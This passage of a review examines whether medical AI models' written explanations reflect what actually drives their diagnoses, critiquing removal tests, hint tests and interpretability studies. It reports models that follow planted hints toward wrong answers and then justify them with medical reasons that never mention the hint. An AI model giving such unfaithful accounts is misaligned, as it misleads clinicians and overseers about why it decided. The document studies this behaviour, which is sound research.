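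A high exam score also doesn't show that a model is only matching patterns. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview six diagnostic cases that researchers had kept unpublished so that no model could have memorised them. Its median score was 97 percent, compared with 74 percent for physicians using ordinary reference sources. With six cases, the difference just missed statistical significance, but a model that could only repeat familiar answers would have scored much lower than o1-preview did.

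Med-PaLM 2's score of 86.5 percent therefore doesn't show how well it would have done with the correct answer removed from the options. Models with similar scores lost between 9 and 38 points on questions altered this way, and Med-PaLM 2 might have been at either end of that range. Google could have tested this, but outsiders can run the altered questions only on BioGPT and ChatDoctor.

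## Do the reasons a model gives determine its diagnosis?

Researchers first tested models' written reasons outside medicine. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 solved examples in which the right option always had the same letter. The models then often picked that letter on new questions. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes, to see whether the answer would change. After they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from one chain of thought, the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144. In 2025 Chen and colleagues placed an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1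 about 39 percent.

The medical studies adopted these methods. Their removal tests check whether a stated reason affected the diagnosis, and their hint tests check whether the stated reasons leave out something that did.

### Deleting the findings that a model cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions drawn at random from the MedQA test set. For the removal test, each model had to answer in up to five steps, giving a reason and an exact quotation from the question at each step. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the model the altered question.

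They therefore deleted evidence from the case rather than sentences from the model's reasoning, so their test can show that a cited finding affected the answer, but not that writing down the reasoning step affected it.

One of the cases shows that deleting a quoted phrase can leave the same information elsewhere in the text. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The first reasoning step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections", but when those words are deleted from the case, the next sentence still mentions several hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". If the model gives the same answer after the deletion, this does not show that the infections were irrelevant to its answer.

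The main measure is causal density:

Causal density = (1/N) Σ changed(i) / T(i)

N is the number of questions, T(i) is the number of steps the model gave for question i, and changed(i) is the number of removals for that question that changed the answer. Two other measures separate harmful removals from helpful ones. The damage rate is the average share of removals that made the answer wrong, among questions the model first answered correctly. The rescue rate is the average share of removals that made the answer right, among questions it first answered wrongly.

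| Model | Correct with the full case | Correct after a removal | Causal density | Damage rate | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 84% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Removing steps left the answer unchanged about nine times in ten. Afolabi and colleagues also subtract the rescue rate from the damage rate. The result is negative for every model, and they conclude that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them.

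That conclusion is wrong because the two rates are percentages of very different totals. ChatGPT at first answered 92 questions correctly and 8 wrongly. On average, a removal made 4.6 of its correct answers wrong (5 percent of 92) and 2.5 of its wrong answers correct (31 percent of 8). The net loss of 2.1 matches the fall from 92 to 90 percent. Claude lost 9.5 correct answers and gained 2.0, and Gemini lost 8.0 and gained 2.4. Removing cited findings lowered the accuracy of all three models, as one would expect if at least some of those findings mattered.

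The paper gives Claude's fall in accuracy as one point in the text but eight points in a table. The table must be right, because the same sums give 86 − 9.5 + 2.0 = 78.5, a fall of 7.5 points.

Even without any removals, the rescue rate would probably exceed the damage rate. Suppose a model always gets 90 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 10. On its first attempt it will typically answer 95 correctly and 5 wrongly. If it answers the same 100 questions again with nothing removed, about half of the 5 wrong answers will become right, a rescue rate of 50 percent. About 2.5 of the 95 right answers will become wrong, a damage rate of 2.6 percent. The damage rate minus the rescue rate is then about minus 47 percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues used the models' default settings and report no control run, so they cannot tell how much of their negative difference arose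 this way.

They discuss whether the models reacted to the strange word "REDACTED" rather than to the missing finding. Although an earlier study found that redaction behaves much like other ways of masking text, they call their result likely evidence of unfaithful explanations rather than proof, and recommend repeating the test with neutral placeholders.

Their figures also imply that removals changed ChatGPT's wrong answers much more often than its right ones, a pattern they don't discuss. If removals changed 10 percent of its answers overall but only 5 percent of the right ones, they must have changed roughly two thirds of the wrong ones.

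### A score for each explanation

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found the same pattern in a larger preprint study and built an argument on it. They put 150 MedQA questions to six models, two of which, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B, are specialised for medicine. Each model gave an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. Bolla and colleagues then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score for a question q and a model m is

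CFS(q, m) = (number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (number of cited concepts)

Bolla and colleagues report an average score of 0.233, which they take to mean that only 23.3 percent of cited concepts were causally necessary. Correct answers scored lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398), which they call the correctness paradox. In their view, a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language.

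#### The newborn

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. Her mother has a history of lithium exposure and alcohol use disorder. The question asks which further finding is most likely. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a disorder caused by a missing piece of chromosome 22. It cited five concepts:

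| Cited concept | Answer after its removal |
|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (the jaw and palate) | Unchanged |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism (too little parathyroid hormone) | Changed |

Three of five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. But the case as Bolla and colleagues print it mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome, which is the model's conclusion, nor hypoparathyroidism, which restates the option it chose, so it is unclear what the software could have removed. If it found nothing to remove, it resubmitted the original question, and these two concepts were counted as "causal" only because the model gave a different answer the second time.

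GPT-4o-mini's answer to this question may well have been unstable. In a separate test, Bolla and colleagues had the case rewritten in three ways meant to keep every clinical detail, and the model's diagnosis changed to a different chromosome disorder for one of the three versions.

#### Numbers that do not agree

The paper's figures conflict in several places. The six models' scores in its table of main results average 0.25, not 0.233. The scores for correct and incorrect answers also average 0.25 (716 answers at 0.212 and 184 at 0.398). A later table, with recommendations for each model, lists GPT-4o-mini's score as 0.23 instead of 0.25, and the stability of DeepSeek-R1's explanations as 0.59 instead of the main table's 0.66. One table marks the difference between MedGemma's correct and incorrect answers as significant, but the note below it describes the difference as not significant.

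These discrepancies are too small to overturn the main finding that most removals left the answer unchanged, but they are a reason not to rely on the third digit of the figures or on small differences between models.

### How often does the answer change by itself?

A bigger problem is that a language model can change its answer even when the question stays the same. Bolla and colleagues also asked each model every unaltered question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. OpenBioLLM departed from its usual answer in 27 percent of those runs, compared with 28 percent after a removal.

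| Model | Answer changed after a removal | Answer differed from the usual one with nothing removed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 33% | 8% | 25 |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% | 17 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% | 11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% | 1 |

OpenBioLLM ties for second place in faithfulness on the published scores. Once the changes that occur anyway are subtracted, it ranks last, and there is almost no sign that its explanations name the findings that mattered to its diagnoses.

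The subtraction is valid only if the removal runs used the same temperature, but Bolla and colleagues do not state the temperature for those runs. If it was zero, chance would explain very little, and the subtraction would be too large. The subtraction could also be too small if they compared each altered run with a single earlier answer instead of the model's usual one, because both answers could then vary. Two runs of a model that gives its usual answer 92 percent of the time would differ about 15 percent of the time, not 8.

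Chance could also produce the correctness paradox. A model's answers tend to vary more on questions that are hard for it, and more of those answers are wrong. Its wrong answers would then change more often after a concept was removed, even if every cited concept were irrelevant. Chance could also explain why models with more consistent answers had lower faithfulness scores (a rank correlation of −0.47). Bolla and colleagues suspect that a consistent model has a stable shortcut. A simpler possibility is that consistent answers are less likely to change, whether by chance or for any other reason.

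Researchers could settle much of this with a control run. They would ask the unaltered question as many times as the altered one, with the same settings, and count only how many more answers change when the question is altered. This adds little work to an experiment that already queries each model hundreds of times.

### Four findings that all matter

Control runs account for changes in the diagnosis that happen by chance. They do not help with the opposite error, in which removing a finding leaves the diagnosis unchanged even though the finding influenced it.

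Suppose a model weighs evidence by adding log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds described earlier. A value of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, and positive values mean chlamydia is more likely than not. For the man with painful urination, the model starts at −3. Four findings (the pain, the unprotected sex, the white cells and the sterile culture) each add 2. The total is −3 + 8 = +5, so the model answers "chlamydia" and cites all four findings, which is a completely faithful explanation.

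| Findings removed | Log-odds | Probability of chlamydia |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | 99.3% |
| Any one | +3 | 95.3% |
| Any two | +1 | 73.1% |
| Any three | −1 | 26.9% |
| All four | −3 | 4.7% |

Removing any single finding leaves the total at +3, so chlamydia is still the most likely answer and the Causal Faithfulness Score is 0 out of 4. A second model that based its diagnosis only on the holiday in Cancun, but cited the same four findings, would also score 0 out of 4. The score therefore cannot be used to distinguish an explanation that gives all of a model's actual reasons from one that gives none of them.

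Removing several findings together can distinguish the two models. The first stops diagnosing chlamydia when any three of the four findings are removed, but the second still diagnoses it without all four because the holiday is still in the text. A case without its main findings is hard for anyone to diagnose, so a changed answer is less surprising and needs a fair comparison.

Measuring probabilities can reveal a finding's effect even when the diagnosis stays the same. Removing any one finding lowers the first model's probability of chlamydia from 99.3 to 95.3 percent. The drop looks small because the probability is close to 100 percent, but in log-odds it is the full 2 points that the finding contributed. The second model's probability would not change. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate these probabilities, and some companies provide them through their software. Otherwise, they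 can be estimated from repeated runs at a temperature of 1. In 200 runs, the first model would name something other than chlamydia about once with the full case and about nine times with one finding missing.

The same idea works for the written steps. *LIFT* (2025) describes a measure from Lanham and colleagues that removes a step together with everything after it:

s(i) = log p(a | q, r(1), …, r(n)) − log p(a | q, r(1), …, r(i−1))

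Here a is the answer, q the question and r(1) to r(n) the steps. If the model gives chlamydia a probability of 95 percent after the whole chain but only 40 percent after the first two steps, s(3) is about 0.87, so the later steps influenced the diagnosis. A value near zero means that the answer was already settled before those steps. Cutting off the end of the chain also leaves more natural text than deleting a sentence from the middle.

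How a model writes its reasoning can affect how much its answer depends on that reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models broke a question into simpler ones and answered those first. When researchers corrupted this reasoning, the models changed their final answer much more often than when researchers corrupted an ordinary chain of thought, which suggests that the models depended more on the decomposed reasoning.

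Redundancy is probably common in medical exam questions, because they usually include several clues to the same answer. Barez and colleagues add that a model's internal routes to an answer can also replace one another. They count a reasoning step as causally irrelevant if removing it doesn't change the answer. This is too strict for diagnosis. A doctor who suspects chlamydia for four good reasons would still suspect it after losing one, and that wouldn't mean the doctor had invented the others. Neither medical study ran its removal test on doctors, so we don't know whether 10 or 23 percent is low by human standards.

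Removal tests have therefore not yet produced a reliable estimate of how often models' medical explanations are faithful. Missing control runs can inflate the published figures, and redundant evidence lowers them.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

Hint tests avoid some of these difficulties, because the researcher knows exactly what changed and the effect can be enormous.

Afolabi and colleagues first tested a subtle cue. Like Turpin and colleagues, they showed each model solved examples, in this case three, in which the right answer was always option B. When B was wrong, the models chose it in only 1 or 2 percent of questions. The pattern never appeared in their explanations, but it had almost no influence on their answers to begin with. Gemini's accuracy did change, falling from 87 percent to 80 when the pattern pointed to the right answer and rising to 97 when it pointed to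 a wrong one. Following the pattern would have had the opposite effect, so something else must be responsible, perhaps the new order of the options.

The blunt cue was a line added to the question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." With the hint pointing to a wrong option, the results on the same 100 questions were:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
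|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Drops in accuracy of 65 to 74 points are too large to be due to chance. Without any cue, each model's accuracy on these questions varied by no more than three points across the three experiments, even though the prompts differed. In most cases, then, the hint decided the answer, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave medical reasons for a wrong option without mentioning the hint.

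Claude mentioned the hint more often than the other models did, but it was no less likely to follow it. It chose the hinted option in 80 percent of the answers that mentioned the hint and in 80 percent of those that did not. These figures mean that Claude followed the wrong hint 80 times and mentioned it in 41 of those cases. The relevant rate is 41 out of 80, because an explanation need not mention a hint that the model did not follow. When the hint pointed to the right option, none of the models ever mentioned it, although it changed between 9 and 14 of each model's answers.

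The zeros may slightly understate how often the models acknowledged the hints. Afolabi and colleagues searched for set phrases such as "the hint suggests" and could have missed less direct acknowledgments, so they describe their rates as lower bounds. They also limited explanations to two to four sentences, and longer ones might have disclosed more. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans compared pairs of answers in which only one mentioned a cue. The answer that left it out was shorter in 69 to 82 percent of pairs, depending on the model.

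One could also defend the models for following the hint, though that would not excuse leaving it out of their explanations. A line that states the correct answer looks like information from the person who set the question, and developers train models to take users' statements seriously. Afolabi and colleagues concede that such compliance may be unsurprising. An honest explanation would have been short and easy to write: "The prompt states that the answer is B."

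#### Seven kinds of hint

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with a wider range of hints. These included a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline, a highlighted option, a clue in structured data and a reminder of the model's own previous response. Each question came in 14 versions with a hint and one without. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and people checked some of its judgements.

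The models differed widely in how often they acknowledged hints. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with public weights, did so in up to 84 percent of cases, while GPT-4o, which had the highest accuracy without hints, did so in only 20 to 30 percent. Ji and colleagues left OpenAI's o4-mini-high out of this comparison because it often wrote out no reasoning. Chua and Evans also found more disclosure in reasoning models. Barez and colleagues report their figures as 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. These differences suggest that training greatly affects how often a model discloses hints.

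Ji and colleagues' definition of their faithfulness score does not match their results. As printed, the score is the share of all hinted questions on which the model switched to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint. A model that ignored every hint would score zero. QwQ-32B could reach 84 percent only by switching to the hinted option on at least 84 percent of the questions, yet they report that it resisted hints better than average. They probably divided by the number of answers that switched, which is the sensible choice.

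With that denominator, the lack of control runs matters again. Ji and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and compared each hinted answer with a single unhinted one. If a model switched to the hinted option by chance, they would count the switch as influenced by the hint and count the model's failure to mention the hint against it. This may have affected their result for reminders of a previous response, which rarely changed an answer and had an average acknowledgement rate below 10 percent. When a hint has little effect, a larger share of the few switches will be accidental, and an accurate explanation of those would not mention the hint.

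### What physicians and patients noticed

In their last experiment, Afolabi and colleagues looked at how answers from the same three commercial models appear to readers. Each model briefly answered 30 questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask for medical advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
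|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness among the three models, while the laypeople trusted all three about equally. For Gemini, laypeople tended to put more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but for ChatGPT and Claude the correlation was close to zero. ChatGPT's more accurate answers were somewhat harder for laypeople to understand. These correlations are rough because they are based on 30 questions and the raters agreed only moderately.

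The physicians' ratings measure plausibility, although Afolabi and colleagues introduce them as assessments of faithfulness. The three models received almost identical scores for logical consistency, even though Claude had disclosed half of the wrong hints and the other two had disclosed none. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that readers cannot recognize a faithful explanation by reading it, but it is not a direct test because the two experiments used different questions.

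### Must a faithful explanation mention the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's failure to mention a hint does not prove its explanation unfaithful. A short text cannot report everything that influenced an answer. They would call an explanation incomplete if it accurately described only part of the process.

Suppose someone adds "A professor thinks the answer is syphilis" to the case of the man with painful urination. The model now writes that unprotected sex is a risk factor for syphilis and that the sore may have healed, and answers "syphilis". Its reasoning doesn't mention the professor. But the hint may have steered the model towards these arguments, which then led it to syphilis. In that case the written reasons did help determine the answer.

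Zaman and Srivastava tested this with questions that require several steps of general knowledge, none of them medical. They separated two effects of a hint on the probability p of the hinted answer:

Direct effect = average of p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Indirect effect = average of p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

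In an invented example, the model first gives syphilis a probability of 5 percent. Adding the hint but keeping the model's original reasoning raises this to 25 percent, a direct effect of 20 points. If the hint is removed but the reasoning the model wrote with it is pasted in, the probability is 45 percent, an indirect effect of 40 points. Most of the hint's influence would have passed through the written reasoning.

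For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three of the smaller models tested, on every set of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20 percent of the answers whose reasoning the hint test had classified as unfaithful, and in one setting it changed 60 percent. Written reasoning can therefore affect a model's answer even when it leaves out something important.

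The language model that judged the reasoning found only 31 percent of the mentions of the hint that people found, so some explanations counted as omitting the hint had mentioned it. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated part of the analysis using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, their findings held.

Another of their arguments is less convincing. They sampled many explanations for each question and measured how likely at least one was to mention the hint. For one model, at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor hint about 90 percent of the time, which they take as a sign that the model had been leaving the hint out for lack of space. But if each explanation had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one in 16 would mention it about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.87^16). A clinician, who normally reads one explanation, would then usually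 see no mention of the hint. For cues in metadata or in the marking of the options, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention in the smaller models.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning clearly shaped its answers, but that the model usually didn't disclose this influence. The experiments inserted a thought into the model's reasoning, for instance that it should avoid naming Lincoln. Its answers normally included the expected item 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.4 percent when the inserted thought gave an extreme reason for avoiding it and 43.6 percent when the reason was plausible. The model disclosed the influence in only 5.1 percent of cases with an extreme reason and 35.3 percent with a plausible one.

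Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of an explanation false. Chen and colleagues, who documented many such omissions, still consider reasoning traces useful for spotting undesired behaviour, though they warn against relying on them alone. For a clinician, however, the omission may matter most. Hints in a hospital include a suspected diagnosis in a referral letter or a patient's own theory. If the letter about this man reads "probable syphilis" and the model gives the same diagnosis, citing only medical reasons, the clinician will think that two independent assessments agree, when the model may only have repeated the letter.

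## What can be learned from inside the model

If a referral letter reads "probable syphilis" and a model gives the same diagnosis, a hint test can show whether the letter changed its answer, but someone has to suspect the letter first. According to Barez and colleagues, when a model takes a hidden shortcut and its written reasoning is still coherent, only access to its internals can expose the shortcut. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of sums. When it was asked for its method, its explanation was that it had added the digits and carried the one. Barez and colleagues slightly overstate the need for internal access, because a researcher who guesses a shortcut can often test for it by changing the text, so looking inside helps most with shortcuts that nobody has guessed.

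A model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, are too numerous to read one by one. ChatDoctor has 32 layers, inherited from LLaMA-7B, and each outputs 4,096 numbers per token, so a 200-token vignette produces about 26 million numbers. Researchers have several methods for interpreting them, some of which show only that a piece of information is present in the model, while others show that it affects the answer.

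### Attention maps

Within each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it calculates weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information the token takes from itself and from each earlier token. An attention map displays these weights. For the man with painful urination, it might show that the word "negative" in the culture result receives 30 percent of the weight for the last token before the diagnosis.

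An attention map would show where information came from, but not what it was or whether it affected the diagnosis. After a few layers, the numbers stored at the word "negative" also contain information from earlier words, perhaps including "Cancun". Later layers may not use the information they receive. Each layer also has many sets of attention weights, so a researcher who looks through enough maps will probably find one that looks medically sensible.

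*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared attention maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities on chest X-rays. When rewording a question changed the model's answer, 8.4 percent of the attention fell inside the box, compared with 14.2 percent when the answer stayed the same. The paper calls this overlap an imperfect proxy for using the image. When the X-rays were replaced with plain grey images, MedGemma-27B, one of Google's medical models with public weights, gave the same answer 85 percent of the time. This result is a good reason not to rely on the maps, although a model that answers "no" by default could have used the real image and reached the same answer.

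### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for the culture result, they could run thousands of vignettes through the model, half with a sterile culture and half with bacterial growth, and record the activations h at one layer. They would then fit a formula such as

p(sterile) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the formula predicts the culture result in new vignettes, the layer contains that information in a form that is easy to read out.

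A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe for the mother's rheumatoid arthritis would probably work because the vignette mentions her condition, even though it should not affect the diagnosis. A probe for chlamydia, which the vignette never names, would be more informative. If it worked before the model wrote its answer, the model would have computed something correlated with the diagnosis, though that might only be the combination of symptoms.

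Probes can also find information that a text rarely states. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, trained one to predict whether a patient was Black or white from hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3 percent of which mentioned race. They tested two versions of Gemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google. The most predictive internal signal ranked a random Black patient above a random white patient 63 percent of the time in the smaller version and 72 percent in the larger one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models therefore picked up some information about race from other details in the notes, but this result alone does not show that race affected any medical answer.

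### Activation patching

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the model. In activation patching, they run the model on two cases, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

Take two vignettes that differ only in the culture, which is sterile in one and grows *E. coli* in the other. In an invented example, the model's log-odds of chlamydia against a bladder infection are +5 for the sterile culture and −3 for *E. coli*. Researchers now run the sterile case again, but at one layer they replace the activations for the culture result with those from the *E. coli* case. The log-odds fall to +1. The share of the culture's effect that passes through this part of the model is

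(original − patched) / (original − other case) = (5 − 1) / (5 − (−3)) = 50 percent

The model still answers "chlamydia", but the experiment has shown that these activations influence its diagnosis. As a control, the researchers could copy activations from another patient with a sterile culture, which should change very little.

A small effect is harder to interpret because the same information may also pass through another part of the model, just as a diagnosis can still hold without one finding when several others support it. A large effect can also be misleading, because the copied numbers may put the model into a state that no real case would produce.

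Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with public weights. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94 percent were women. They then took the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them to the last token of the disease's name in layer 18. The copied activations did not switch the patients' gender at their original strength, but at twice that strength every patient was male. These activations can therefore control the patient's gender, but because they had to be amplified, it is unclear how much they affect it in ordinary use.

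The team also gave the model 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. Patching in "Female" rather than "Male" raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.5 percentage points, and "Black" rather than "White" raised it by about 8 points. Writing the patient's gender or race into the prompt shifted the answers in the same direction, by 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race.

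For diagnosis, they used one case for gender and another for race, and had the model write 500 ranked lists of possible diseases. The average position of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between male and female patients and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant. But repeating one case 500 times gives a precise result only for that case, and a difference of a quarter of a place would rarely matter to a doctor.

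### Sparse autoencoders

Patching shows that some numbers matter, but not what they mean. A single number in a layer usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a much longer list f, in which almost every entry is zero:

f = g(A · h + a)

h ≈ B · f + b

Here g sets small values to zero, and training adjusts A, a, B and b so that the second line closely reproduces h from only a few active (nonzero) entries of f. Each entry of f is called a feature. The autoencoder that Sadanandan and Behzadan used had 16,384 features, of which about 77 were active for any one token. For the man with painful urination, one feature might be active where the text mentions the sterile culture, and another wherever a text concerns sexually transmitted infections.

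Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having a language model read them, so the name depends on which texts they choose. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that a public database labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In hospital notes, it was active on descriptions of heart valve replacement. Autoencoders trained for medicine may reduce this problem. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a feature for infectious mononucleosis whose label had a perfect F1 score. This is good evidence that the label fits, but it does not show that the feature contributes to a diagnosis of mononucleosis.

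#### The tone of a question

Researchers can test whether a feature affects the answer by switching it off or turning it up. Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 cases in which MedGemma-4B changed its answer about a chest X-ray after they reworded the question. One feature responded to how formal the question sounded. It was strongly active for "Is cardiomegaly present?" but barely active for "Big heart?", and the model was more likely to answer "no" when the feature was active.

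Removing this feature's contribution to the change moved the balance between "yes" and "no" an average of 45 percent of the way back towards the original answer, and 23 of the 158 answers flipped back. Using the same 158 cases to identify the feature may have made the result look stronger. But on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the share of answers that changed with rewording also fell, from 42.4 to 33.8 percent, when the feature was switched off, while accuracy dropped by 1.5 points.

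Looking inside the model can reveal influences such as a formal tone making a finding less likely. Few doctors would suspect this, and an explanation in medical terms would be unlikely to include it.

#### Race in the notes and in the answers

The feature that best predicted race in Ahsan and Wallace's probe was active at "African American", but also at mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. They increased its activation while the two Gemma models processed 500 hospital summaries and answered whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing the activation of a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

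None of the models' written explanations mentioned race, although the prompt had told the models to begin by stating it. As in a hint test, the explanations left out a factor that the researchers knew had changed the answers.

However, Ahsan and Wallace had chosen how far to turn up the feature by looking for a setting that produced many "yes" answers in fluent text. The increases of 51 and 80 points therefore measure the feature's effect at that setting, not its normal effect. To examine more realistic tasks, they wrote the patient's race into otherwise identical cases and compared the log-odds of "yes". They then switched off all the race features they had identified, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

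| Question about the patient | Gemma 2 version | Log-odds of "yes", Black minus white | Reduction with race features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk of cocaine abuse? | Smaller | 0.15 | None |
| At risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy? | Smaller | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Should get pain medication? | Smaller | 0.17 | None |
| At risk of uterine fibroids? | Larger | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Should get pain medication? | Larger | −0.20 | None |

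The gap of 0.51 means the odds of "yes" were about 1.7 times as high when the note described the patient as Black. Switching off the features labeled as race removed only about a tenth of this gap. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks the models may spread information about race widely and mix it with clinical concepts.

Switching off these features in a hospital's model would not remove the bias. Simply telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, though it overcorrected in the cocaine task.

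### Following a diagnosis through Claude

An attribution graph connects features into a chain from the prompt to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku at Anthropic, as follows:

1. They train a replacement model that imitates much of the original's computation with 30 million features. For each prompt, they copy the attention weights from the original and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
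2. Software calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token.
3. They discard weak connections and group related features by hand.
4. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In the main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude had to name the one other symptom a clinician should ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure.

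The prompt does not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active inside the model. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features and then those for the other findings. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which could also explain the pain, were active too. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two that Claude was most likely to name.

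Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for other symptoms of preeclampsia became inactive, and Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. So the model had represented a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned, and that diagnosis determined which question it suggested. Claude also named preeclampsia when explaining its answer, so at least that part of the explanation was faithful.

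This is much stronger evidence of diagnostic reasoning than an exam score, but it comes from one textbook case. The paper gives three more medical examples with graphs but describes no such intervention for them. In one, a man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude suggested asking about chest pain and gave a long, medically sensible rationale, which began with possible heart failure or another heart problem and then listed conditions that chest pain could indicate, starting with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Features for acute coronary syndrome were active, but the man's symptoms contributed only weakly to them. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Claude was really comparing how likely chest pain would be in coronary disease and in heart failure.

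"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, medical or not. The published examples come from these successes, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes. A similar graph for the man with painful urination might show whether the sterile culture or the trip to Cancun contributed more to "chlamydia", but it might equally be too tangled to read.

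### Has anyone done this in medicine?

All four studies that changed activations on medical questions appeared before the October 2026 review by Jiang and colleagues, who nevertheless write that they found no clinical work that performs causal mediation on internal representations or measures how far a model's internal reasoning diverges from its written reasoning. They add that such research exists only outside medicine.

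Causal mediation, a narrower term than patching, means measuring how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through a particular part of the model. Two of the studies did this. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much of the effect of rewording passed through one feature, and Ahsan and Wallace measured how much of the gap between Black and white patients disappeared without the race features. Ahsan and Wallace also compared an internal cause with the written reasons.

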